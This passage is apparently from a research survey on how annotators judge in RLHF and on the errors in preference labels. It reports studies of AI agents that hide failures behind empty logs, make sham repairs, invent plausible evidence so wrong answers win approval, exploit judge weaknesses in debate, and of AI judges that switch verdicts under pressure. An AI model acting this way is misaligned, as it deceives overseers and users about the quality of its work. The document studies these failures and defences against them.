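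A more flexible model gave separate weights to the value of the clip's starting position, its total reward and the value of its final position. Summed reward corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The best-fitting weights were in the proportions −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but gave its starting position only about half the weight that regret does. This model's loss was 0.55, so regret explains the choices better than summed reward does, but not completely.

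The researchers deliberately included many pairs for which the two models make different predictions, so the difference in fit could be smaller on ordinary pairs. Excluding people who misunderstood the game may also have favoured the regret model, which assumes that annotators can spot a good decision.

When the researchers learned rewards from about 18 to 90 of these labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With about 180 or more labels, both models always did.

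They also simulated annotators on 100 random grids, with each model learning from labels it had generated itself. With 30 labels, the regret learner reached near-optimal driving on 83 grids and the summed-reward learner on 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91. Both learners did worse with the other model's labels, but the summed-reward learner then did better than the regret learner. A developer who does not know how annotators judge therefore has reason to be cautious about switching models.

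### What unlimited labels reveal

Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of regret-based labels can identify the best policies, though not necessarily the exact rewards. The proof assumes that annotators compare every possible pair of clips of a given length and, for each pair, choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time. A clip made up entirely of best decisions has zero regret, and every other clip has more. The clips that no other clip beats therefore show which actions are best in each situation.

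One problem with labels based on summed reward is that, even when error-free, they give only the order of outcomes, which is not enough to judge a gamble. Regret-based labels avoid this problem because they compare the decision to gamble with the decision to play safe. In simulations where a risky move was equally likely to bring a prize or a loss, the learner trained on regret-based labels reached near-optimal behaviour on every grid. The learner trained on summed-reward labels failed on all ten grids where the prize was 1,000 and the possible loss was 50.

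Another problem is that, in a task that can end early, adding a constant to the reward for every step can reverse the goal without changing any comparison between clips of equal length. For example, if the reward for each move changes from −1 to 1, a van that should have hurried to its destination should now never arrive. The researchers had collected extra pairs for the delivery game, including clips that ended early, to help the summed-reward model. Without the early-ending clips, that model scored −12.7 and the regret model scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1.

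When clips are a single step long, labels based on summed reward contain no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. This is a further problem because different discount factors can make different actions best.

### Mistaking regret for reward

If people generally judge clips as they did in the delivery game, many developers are fitting a summed-reward model to labels that mostly reflect regret. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what the system learns in that case.

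Both models add up a number for each step and apply the logistic function to the difference between the two clips' totals. A learner that assumes summed reward therefore learns the optimal advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), from regret-based labels. The optimal advantage is one step's regret with the sign reversed, so it is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the river example, the learner scores the bridge 0 and the ford −1.2, then treats these scores as rewards.

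If the scores are exact, this mistake doesn't change which policies are best, because no policy can total more than 0 and only those that always take a best action reach 0. Learning a policy can also be faster, because each action's score already includes its long-term consequences.

But the learner no longer has a separate reward for crossing the river. If the bridge falls into disrepair and is open only 10% of the time, it is worth −0.8 on average, so the ford, at −0.4, is the better choice. A system with the true rewards and the new odds could work this out, while one relying on the old advantage scores would keep choosing the bridge.

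Estimated scores cause problems even if nothing in the world changes, because comparing clips of equal length can't reveal whether the same constant has been added to every move's score. On the grid where every move has a reward of −1, a move away from the destination has an advantage of −2, and a move back has an advantage of 0. If the learner's scores are all 1.5 too high, each trip away and back adds 1 to the total, so the van can score more by repeating this forever than by arriving.

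The problem disappears if the system takes the action with the highest score at each step, because adding a constant to every score does not change which is highest. Knox and colleagues compared this approach with treating the scores as rewards in 1,080 simulated runs. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers had correctly predicted which approach would do better, based on whether going in circles earned a positive total and whether the best policy finished the task. Training on clips that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for every further step, reduced the error but did not remove it.

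### Changing the annotators

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make annotators choose between clips in the way a preference model assumes they do. In one experiment, they showed each clip's total reward or regret beside it, without telling people to use the numbers. In another, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose, with practice and feedback. The simplest change was to replace the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements of summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements of regret.

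The table gives the percentage of choices that an error-free version of the intended model predicted, first for a control group and then for the group that received the change.

| Change | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then judging a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
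| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the quantity had a large effect for both models, but developers can do this only if they already know the true reward. Training people is more practical, and its effect on summed-reward judgements carried over to a new game about a spaceship. Regret training had no such effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out, since those who had learned it found it harder to concentrate. The control group already matched the regret model 73% of the time, which also left less room for improvement.

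The researchers also tested the wording in a game where tunnels sent the van to random places. Asking about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 66% to 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. They intended another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to make people consider where the van ended up, including any luck on the way, but the labels people gave in response fitted the regret model significantly better than the control group's did.

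These results come from groups of nine or ten people, except for the display experiment, which had about 40 in each group. The significance tests treated individual labels as the units, so they are little help in estimating how much the effects would vary with different people.

Most of the changes also improved the learned rewards. The researchers attribute one exception, summed-reward training in the original game, to a shortage of clips that ended early. Regret training improved the rewards learned in the spaceship game even though the labels fitted the regret model no better than before, so closer fit can't fully explain the improvements.

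Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward. This is plausible in the delivery game, where the researchers had told everyone what each event was worth and could check the learned reward against those values. For chatbot answers, there are no known values to check against. If training led annotators to stop caring about something, their labels could fit the preference model better while becoming a worse guide to what they originally wanted.

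People followed rules that they only partly accepted. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), agreement averaged 4.2 among those taught summed reward in the original game and 6.3 among those taught regret. This disagreement need not mislead the learner. If labels accurately reveal the reward for each step, a planning algorithm can compute the long-term consequences that annotators had to ignore. But the learner must then interpret the labels by the rule that annotators followed.

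The unaltered control question was not neutral, since it produced labels much closer to regret than to summed reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues liken preference labels to survey answers, which depend on how the question is asked. They also suggest deliberately collecting both judgements of outcomes and judgements of decisions. For a lottery, the first would show that winning is better than losing, and the second that buying a ticket is a mistake.

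### Options the person never considered

Regret depends on the best available decision, so an annotator who overlooks an option may judge regret differently from the learner. For example, annotators who don't know about a shortcut may see nothing wrong with the long way round. A learner designed on the assumption that they know about the shortcut will infer that they like the long way.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this sort of error in a more general setting, where the learner has to guess which options a person chose from. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. They never consider a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf, so their choice is no evidence of their tastes in packaging, price or quantity. But a learner that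 assumes they compared the two packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

The researchers simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava. The learner had a list of the routes it assumed the person had considered, and they measured how much reward it lost when that list was wrong, compared with a learner that had the right list. When the person had considered the best route and the learner's list included it, the average loss was close to zero. It was 0.04 if the list was too short and −0.04 if it was too long, so the longer list helped slightly. When the person had missed the best route but the learner's list included it, the average loss was 0.23 if the list also contained every route the person had considered, and 2.06 if it left some of them out.

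A theorem explains the near-zero results. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped, then the average loss is exactly zero, because swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain. Individual mistakes can still do harm. Real people probably break the second condition, since they are more likely to overlook options than to consider ones the learner has missed.

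In the worst case, the learner infers the opposite of what the person prefers. Say a person sees two options worth 0 and 1 and takes the second, but the learner assumes the options were worth 1, 5 and 9. The person then seems to have picked the worst option on purpose. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, which makes this error less likely because the set will usually include something worse than the person's choice, although it would not have prevented the mistake about the peanuts.

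Comparisons avoid much of this difficulty because, as Freedman and colleagues note, the options are the two things shown. But this assumes the annotator looks at both. If an annotator picks the best of four chatbot answers after reading only two, converting that choice into pairs records the chosen answer as preferred to two answers they never read.

### From clips to chatbot answers

The evidence that people judge by regret comes from grid games whose rules the participants had just learned, not from comparisons of chatbot replies. When a conversation ends after one reply, it hardly matters whether people judge by regret or by reward. Both replies respond to the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the reply with the higher reward also has the lower regret.

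In longer conversations, the models can predict different choices. Suppose someone asks why their bread did not rise but gives few details. One reply guesses that the yeast was dead, and another asks how old the yeast was and how warm the kitchen was. The guess may be more useful immediately, but the question may lead to a better diagnosis on the next turn. An annotator who considers only the immediate reward would pick the guess, and one who considers regret could pick the question.

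Knox and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that standard chatbot training treats each reply as if nothing came after it. If labels reflect immediate reward, this approach ignores later benefits and so undervalues useful questions. If they reflect regret, the learned score already includes the benefit of later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is right for the whole conversation. The training calculation is the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues favour the regret interpretation because it fitted people's choices better on the grid and does not require assuming that later turns are worthless. However, the best continuation of a conversation is harder to foresee than the best route for a van.

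Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for language models that carry out longer tasks. Someone comparing two records of an AI agent repairing a program, for example, faces much the same choice as with the bridge and the ford. One agent may finish sooner by running a command that could have deleted the user's files but did not. An annotator who judges the outcome would prefer that agent, while one who judges the decisions would count the risk against it, if the record shows it.

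## Judging an AI system from incomplete observations

Records of an agent's work are often incomplete. An agent that repairs a program may run hundreds of commands, while its annotator sees only a short log or the finished program. Annotators therefore compare what they think the agents did, whereas the standard noise model assumes they compare what the agents actually did. An agent can change what annotators think it did without doing better work.

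Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training learns from such judgements. They add two things to the logistic model. The observation function, O, gives what the annotator sees, O(h), when the full history of events is h. The annotator's belief, B(h | o), is the probability that the annotator gives to history h after seeing o. Several histories can produce the same log, so the annotator values a log by averaging over them:

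W(o) = sum over all histories h of B(h | o) × G(h)

Here G(h) is the total reward of history h, and W(o) is the believed value of the log. The annotator then chooses between two logs by the logistic rule:

P(o₁ over o₂) = σ(β[W(o₁) − W(o₂)])

These annotators know what they want, average correctly and make only random slips. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption and expect the problems with real annotators to be at least as bad.

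### What training learns

An ordinary learner assumes that the annotator saw everything. It therefore looks for a score S(h) for each history such that σ(β[S(h₁) − S(h₂)]) matches the observed choice rates. Each choice rate fixes one gap, so a match requires:

S(h₁) − S(h₂) = W(O(h₁)) − W(O(h₂))

If h₂ stays fixed as a reference while h₁ varies, this becomes:

S(h) = W(O(h)) + a constant

The learner has recovered the value people believe each history has, based on what they see of it. More labels can't correct this, because the proof already assumes the learner knows the exact choice rates. The proof also assumes that a given history always produces the same log and that the learner can give each history any score. DPO leads to the same result, because it fits the same curve to the same labels.

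Suppose two agents install software, the reward is 1 if the software works and 0 if it doesn't, and β is 1. The honest agent succeeds 70% of the time, and its log shows every failure. The silent agent succeeds 60% of the time and always leaves an empty log. The annotator believes an empty log means a 90% chance of success, perhaps because it usually did mean success with earlier agents.

The annotator picks a visible success over an empty log 52% of the time, and an empty log over a visible failure 71% of the time. From these rates the learner infers scores of 1 for a visible success, 0.9 for an empty log and 0 for a visible failure. The silent agent always scores 0.9, while the honest agent averages 0.70, so training selects the silent agent even though it does worse work.

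A more suspicious annotator would prevent this, because the honest agent wins whenever the annotator puts the chance of success behind an empty log below 70%. An annotator who knew that the silent agent succeeds 60% of the time would value its logs correctly on average. Lang and colleagues prove this for any annotator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they call this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so a belief that was accurate at the start can become outdated.

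Sometimes no set of labels would teach the right behaviour. In a case adapted from Lang and colleagues, an agent can make a careful repair, which usually works but occasionally fails visibly, make a sham repair, which always looks like a working one, or stop and report failure. If the labels favour what looks like a working repair, training selects the sham because it never fails visibly. If they favour reported failure, training selects stopping. The careful repair never ranks above both alternatives, whatever choice rates the annotator adopts.

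### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues use two averages to measure how far the believed value of a run is from its true value. The overestimation error is the average amount by which the believed value exceeds the true value, counting runs where it doesn't as zero. The underestimation error is the average shortfall, calculated the same way.

The silent agent fails in 40% of its runs, and the annotator values each failure at 0.9 instead of 0, so its average overestimation is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. It succeeds in the other 60%, and the annotator values each success at 0.9 instead of 1, so its average underestimation is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The difference, 0.30, equals the believed value of 0.90 minus the true value of 0.60. The same relation holds for every policy:

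average overestimation − average underestimation = believed value − true value

Two kinds of failure follow, each defined by comparison with a reference policy, which here is the best one by true value:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy has more overestimation than the reference and a higher believed value.
- *Overjustification* means that a policy has less underestimation than the reference and a lower true value.

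The silent agent shows deceptive inflation because it raises overestimation from the honest agent's 0 to 0.36 and believed value from 0.70 to 0.90. It does not show overjustification, because underestimation also rises.

Overjustification comes from annotators who are too suspicious. Suppose the annotator gives an agent with an empty log a 50% chance of having succeeded. One agent leaves empty logs and succeeds 70% of the time. Another spends some of its effort on detailed reports and succeeds 60% of the time. Training selects the agent that writes reports, because its average rating is 0.60 and the other's is 0.50. Average underestimation falls from 0.35 to 0, but the share of installations that work also falls, from 70% to 60%. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next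 steps.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur under three conditions. A given history must always produce the same observation. The trained policy must have the highest possible believed value but not the highest true value. The reference policy must have the highest true value but not the highest believed value. Moving from the reference policy to the trained one then raises believed value and lowers true value, so believed value minus true value increases. By the relation above, either overestimation rises or underestimation falls. If overestimation rises, the trained policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because believed value also rises. If underestimation falls, it meets that of overjustification, because true value also falls.

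The last condition excludes ties. If the annotator took an empty log to mean a 70% chance of success, the honest and silent agents would have equal believed values, and training could produce either. The silent agent would be worse but would meet neither definition.

Neither failure requires intent, because the definitions refer only to averages. An agent whose logging tool had broken would count as deceptively inflating its performance if training selected it for its empty logs. Lang and colleagues still use the word "deceptive" because they adopt a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Here that outcome is a higher training score. The agent may also conceal a problem it didn't cause. In one of their examples, an agent that starts in a bad situation by chance learns to skip a useful step because taking it would reveal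 the bad start.

They also trained small simulated agents on labels from simulated annotators. In one task, an agent installing graphics software could suppress its error messages, and it switched to ordinary logging at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted. In a similar task, where the agent could produce a long log that the annotator disliked reading, the theory was right in all but four of the settings they tried.

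### Correcting for the annotator's beliefs

A learner that knew what the annotator saw and believed could try to work backwards to the true rewards. In the installation example, let x be the value of a success behind an empty log and y the value of a failure behind one. The labels give a single equation:

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9

The true values, x = 1 and y = 0, satisfy it, but so do x = 0 and y = 9, which would give the silent agent an average value of 3.6. A learner that settled on the second pair would train agents to fail and hide it.

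Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for what remains undetermined, which is the set of changes to the total rewards that are possible in the task but average to zero under the annotator's beliefs. They write this set as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where ker **B** contains the changes that average to zero and im **Γ** contains the total rewards that can arise from adding up a reward for each situation. The total rewards are identifiable, apart from a constant, exactly when this set contains only zero.

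Knowing more about the rewards can remove the ambiguity. If the annotator cares only about whether the software works, a hidden failure is worth the same as a visible one, so y is 0 and x must be 1. A different kind of log can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose some runs leave a one-line log, which the annotator takes to mean a 50% chance of success, and the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which log it leaves. The labels then give a second equation, 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, and only the true values satisfy both equations.

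Ordinary training chose the wrong action in four simulated cases. A learner with the exact belief model chose the best action in three of them. In the fourth, the agent kept suppressing its error messages. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed them, so the learner could infer only an average of the two values from the labels. According to the theory, one of the three successes could also have gone wrong, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

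### Annotators who see everything but understand less

A complete record doesn't help an annotator who can't follow it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, extend the theory to this case. They also drop the idea that people assign probabilities to entire histories, which is unrealistic for anything complicated. Their annotators think in features, such as whether a proof is correct or a robot has grasped a ball:

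true value = sum over features of (actual strength × worth of the feature)

believed value = sum over features of (believed strength × worth of the feature)

Suppose an annotator reads every line of a clear but mistaken proof and is 90% sure that it is correct. Ordinary training gives the proof credit for its clarity and 90% of the credit it would get for being correct. A learner that knew the annotator's belief could infer from many such labels that the annotator values correctness, and then give this proof credit only for clarity. But the learner would also have to know that the proof is wrong. The theory takes the actual strengths of the features as given, while a developer would have to find them some other way.

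Lang and Forré take their real example from a 2017 experiment in which annotators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. The annotators sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner with an accurate model of the annotators' beliefs would reward grasping instead of hovering.

Some ambiguity can remain here too. If the annotator were 90% sure that each proof was correct, the value of correctness would add the same amount to every score, and no comparison could reveal it. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears when the annotator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur.

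Nobody has a list of the features an annotator has in mind, so they also ask whether a richer belief model could replace the true one. They say that a belief model "covers" the true one if it can represent every set of values and judgements that the true one allows. A covering model can replace the true one as long as it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but this is a preliminary proposal that they do not test.

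*RLHS* (2025) distinguishes these problems from people's errors in predicting what will happen after they finish talking to a system. Someone can read all of a system's advice and think it is good, but the advice can still turn out badly the following week.

### When the belief model is wrong

Ordinary RLHF already uses a wrong model of annotators' beliefs, since it assumes they saw everything. A developer who tried to improve the model would still get some of the beliefs wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred rewards that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be large, however, and depends on how much the annotator's beliefs differ between observations.

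Suppose the learner thinks the annotator sees an empty log and assumes an 80% chance of success, when the annotator actually assumes 90%. The learner combines the annotator's feedback on this log with feedback on the one-line log, for which the annotator assumes an even chance, and infers that a hidden success is worth 1.17 and a hidden failure −0.17. It then values the silent agent at 0.63, close to the true 0.60, and still prefers the honest agent.

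The result is much worse if the annotator takes the one-line log as an 85% chance, nearly the same chance as for the empty log. The same mistake about the empty log now leads the learner to value a hidden success at 0.70 and a hidden failure at 1.70. It therefore values the silent agent at 1.10 and prefers it to the honest one. When two observations leave the annotator with similar beliefs, the learner has to infer a lot from a small difference, and an error in the belief model can be larger than that difference.

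In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that researchers have to specify these beliefs by hand, a method that does not carry over to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They leave the flawed evaluation in place and add a monitor, an AI model that reads the agent's full record and writes a critique of any deception. Another model, the verifier, checks the critique against the record. If the verifier accepts it, the agent loses reward and the monitor gains some. The agent and the monitor both keep learning, so the monitor can adapt to new kinds of deception.

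In the installation example, the silent agent's advantage is 0.20 per run. If 40% of runs had hidden failures and the monitor exposed all of them, a penalty above 0.50 for each would make the honest agent the better choice. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the stable outcome is an honest agent and an accurate monitor. This still holds with an imperfect verifier, as long as its errors are too small to make a false critique score higher than a true one.

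In tests with language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a simulated shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. The method needs a record that contains the evidence, so it doesn't cover actions that nobody logged.

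Developers of agents also use AI judges to decide what people review. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human verdicts on AI judges' critiques, annotators reviewed only records in which a judge had flagged at least one error. This saved them from searching long records for mistakes, and they could see each record they reviewed in full. But this selection method could not reveal errors in records that no judge had flagged.

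### Training that raised approval without raising correctness

The best-known human evidence comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to check outputs produced before and after RLHF by language models that are small by today's standards. For a reading task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. For a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

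The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences and once with one trained on people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

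| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong outputs themselves became more convincing. When evaluators judge outputs as right or wrong, overestimation is the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved, so the result looks much like deceptive inflation.

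The participants used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so reduced effort does not explain the result. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed simple tests. In one example, its program passed every test the participant wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. An earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the participant's first test.

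Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute what this shows about normal training. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. The reward models' input did not include the passages. In their rerun of the original setup, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. A model that can't find the right answer and isn't rewarded for finding it can improve its score only by arguing better.

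They then repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but they did not test how much this mattered.

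Wen's team replied that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that the team had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check long documents. The reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique.

The human results still hold for the models Wen and colleagues trained, since the participants did have the passages and approved more wrong answers. The study is weaker evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. It shows what can happen when the reward depends on how answers look and the truth is inaccessible, which is close to the case Lang and colleagues analysed. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that systems trained on ratings from their own users have already misled people.

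### Whether help reduces these errors

An annotator with an AI assistant can see more of the evidence, but may also adopt the assistant's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated these effects in a fact-checking task with 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini. An AI checker was right about 87.7% of them, and individual people about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

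The researchers then gave people ten versions of the AI's help. Showing its verdict, explanation and confidence led people to rely on it too much. Showing only its search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. In the terms of Lang and colleagues' model, quotations add to what the annotator observes, whereas a verdict changes what the annotator believes about things they haven't checked. As people gained practice, however, the quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made people less accurate.

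*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points (not statistically significant) on questions it got wrong. This kind of help makes labels more accurate on average but leaves many errors where the AI is wrong, and training needs annotators to catch those errors.

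People still made such errors after doing research in an experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), reported in *Confirmation bias*. Participants read long answers from GPT-4, which they knew were usually but not always right, and could then check them online. After their research, they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research did not help overall.

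In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss difficult questions with GPT-4, which answered about 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both people and chatbots on their own. They concluded that the participants probably benefited from knowledge the chatbot lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

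Hearing both sides helped more in a larger study, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It included 507 judgements by people about unfamiliar scientific topics, and about half the participants began with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

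Even after a debate, individuals chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Replacing people with AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

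*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes report problems that don't exist.

All these experiments tested people or AI judges on outputs that did not change in response to their verdicts. In RLHF, training changes the outputs in response to annotators' verdicts, so an annotator who catches the current errors may miss those that emerge with further training. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained models through debate. In one, models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models given standard training on AI feedback. In the other, debate improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

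## Reversed labels and unreliable annotators

A label can also be wrong because it records the opposite of what the annotator chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators would notice such a reversal. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer with the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the answer the person had rejected.

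Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a 2005 study, people who had chosen between photographs of faces noticed only 13% of similar swaps at the time.

Wu's experiment tested whether people notice a false record of their choice on a page that no longer shows the alternative. The 91% is not a rate of wrong labels, because participants had chosen before Wu swapped the answers, and an ordinary dataset would have stored those choices. It may also overstate how often people missed the swap. In 69 cases the justification described the answer the person had originally chosen, so some of these people may have remembered it, or noticed the swap and kept quiet. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match with either answer. In the remaining 42, people defended the answer they had rejected.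 One had chosen an explanation that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

The experiment does show that developers can't rely on annotators to catch reversed records, and that a sensible written justification doesn't mean the label beside it is correct. Wu cites a real case of reversed records in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where a scoring bug was discovered only months after release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

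### AI judges under the same test

Wu then tested fifteen AI models as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, none of them among today's strongest. Each model picked the better of two answers and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had picked the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

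The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier reply was still in the conversation. When Wu had them state a choice without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another version, the message reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time. An AI judge that labels training data usually gives one verdict, unchallenged, so this result matters mainly when the judge's instructions hint at a preferred answer.

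### Training on reversed labels

To measure how much reversed labels harm reward models, Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, reversed a share of them at random, and trained models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. Wu then measured accuracy and reward margin on 8,552 held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model gave the chosen answer the higher score, and reward margin is the average difference between the two scores.

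Reversing 16.3% of labels halved the small model's margin, and reversing 32.6% halved the large model's. Accuracy changed little, with the small model losing 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and 4.5 when 30% were. Its accuracy fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

A smaller margin is harmless in itself, since halving every reward gap leaves the ranking unchanged. Changes in which answer the model prefers are a better sign of damage. Reversing 30% of labels changed the small model's preference on 20% of the held-out pairs. About 12% of pairs went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points. The scores also came to depend more on length, and the model tended to score longer answers higher even after training with half the labels reversed.

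When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, the signal stayed mostly intact, but reversing the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. Wu argues that judgements are least stable on close calls, so real errors may do more harm than random ones. But this experiment is harsher than real annotation. Annotators who cannot tell two answers apart will get about half of the close calls wrong, whereas Wu reversed all of them, which teaches the model a consistently wrong rule for such pairs.

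Wu also tested the reward models on best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored every model's picks. By that measure, its own picks beat a random answer by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and vanished at 50%. But every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as N grew. This would happen even with random scores, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four, so a developer can't detect the problem by checking whether the reward model's scores rise.

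Ordinary logistic noise is much less harmful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided training may move the policy far enough. The growth rate is the same whether the labels are error-free or have logistic noise. Labels also still carry a usable signal when fewer than half are randomly reversed, and a developer who knows the reversal rate can correct for it with a simple formula.

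### Correcting for a known flip rate

Let p be the true rate, the share of labels that would favour answer A if every label recorded what the annotator preferred. Let e be the flip rate, the chance that a label is reversed. A recorded label favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred B and the label flipped:

observed rate = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

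Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

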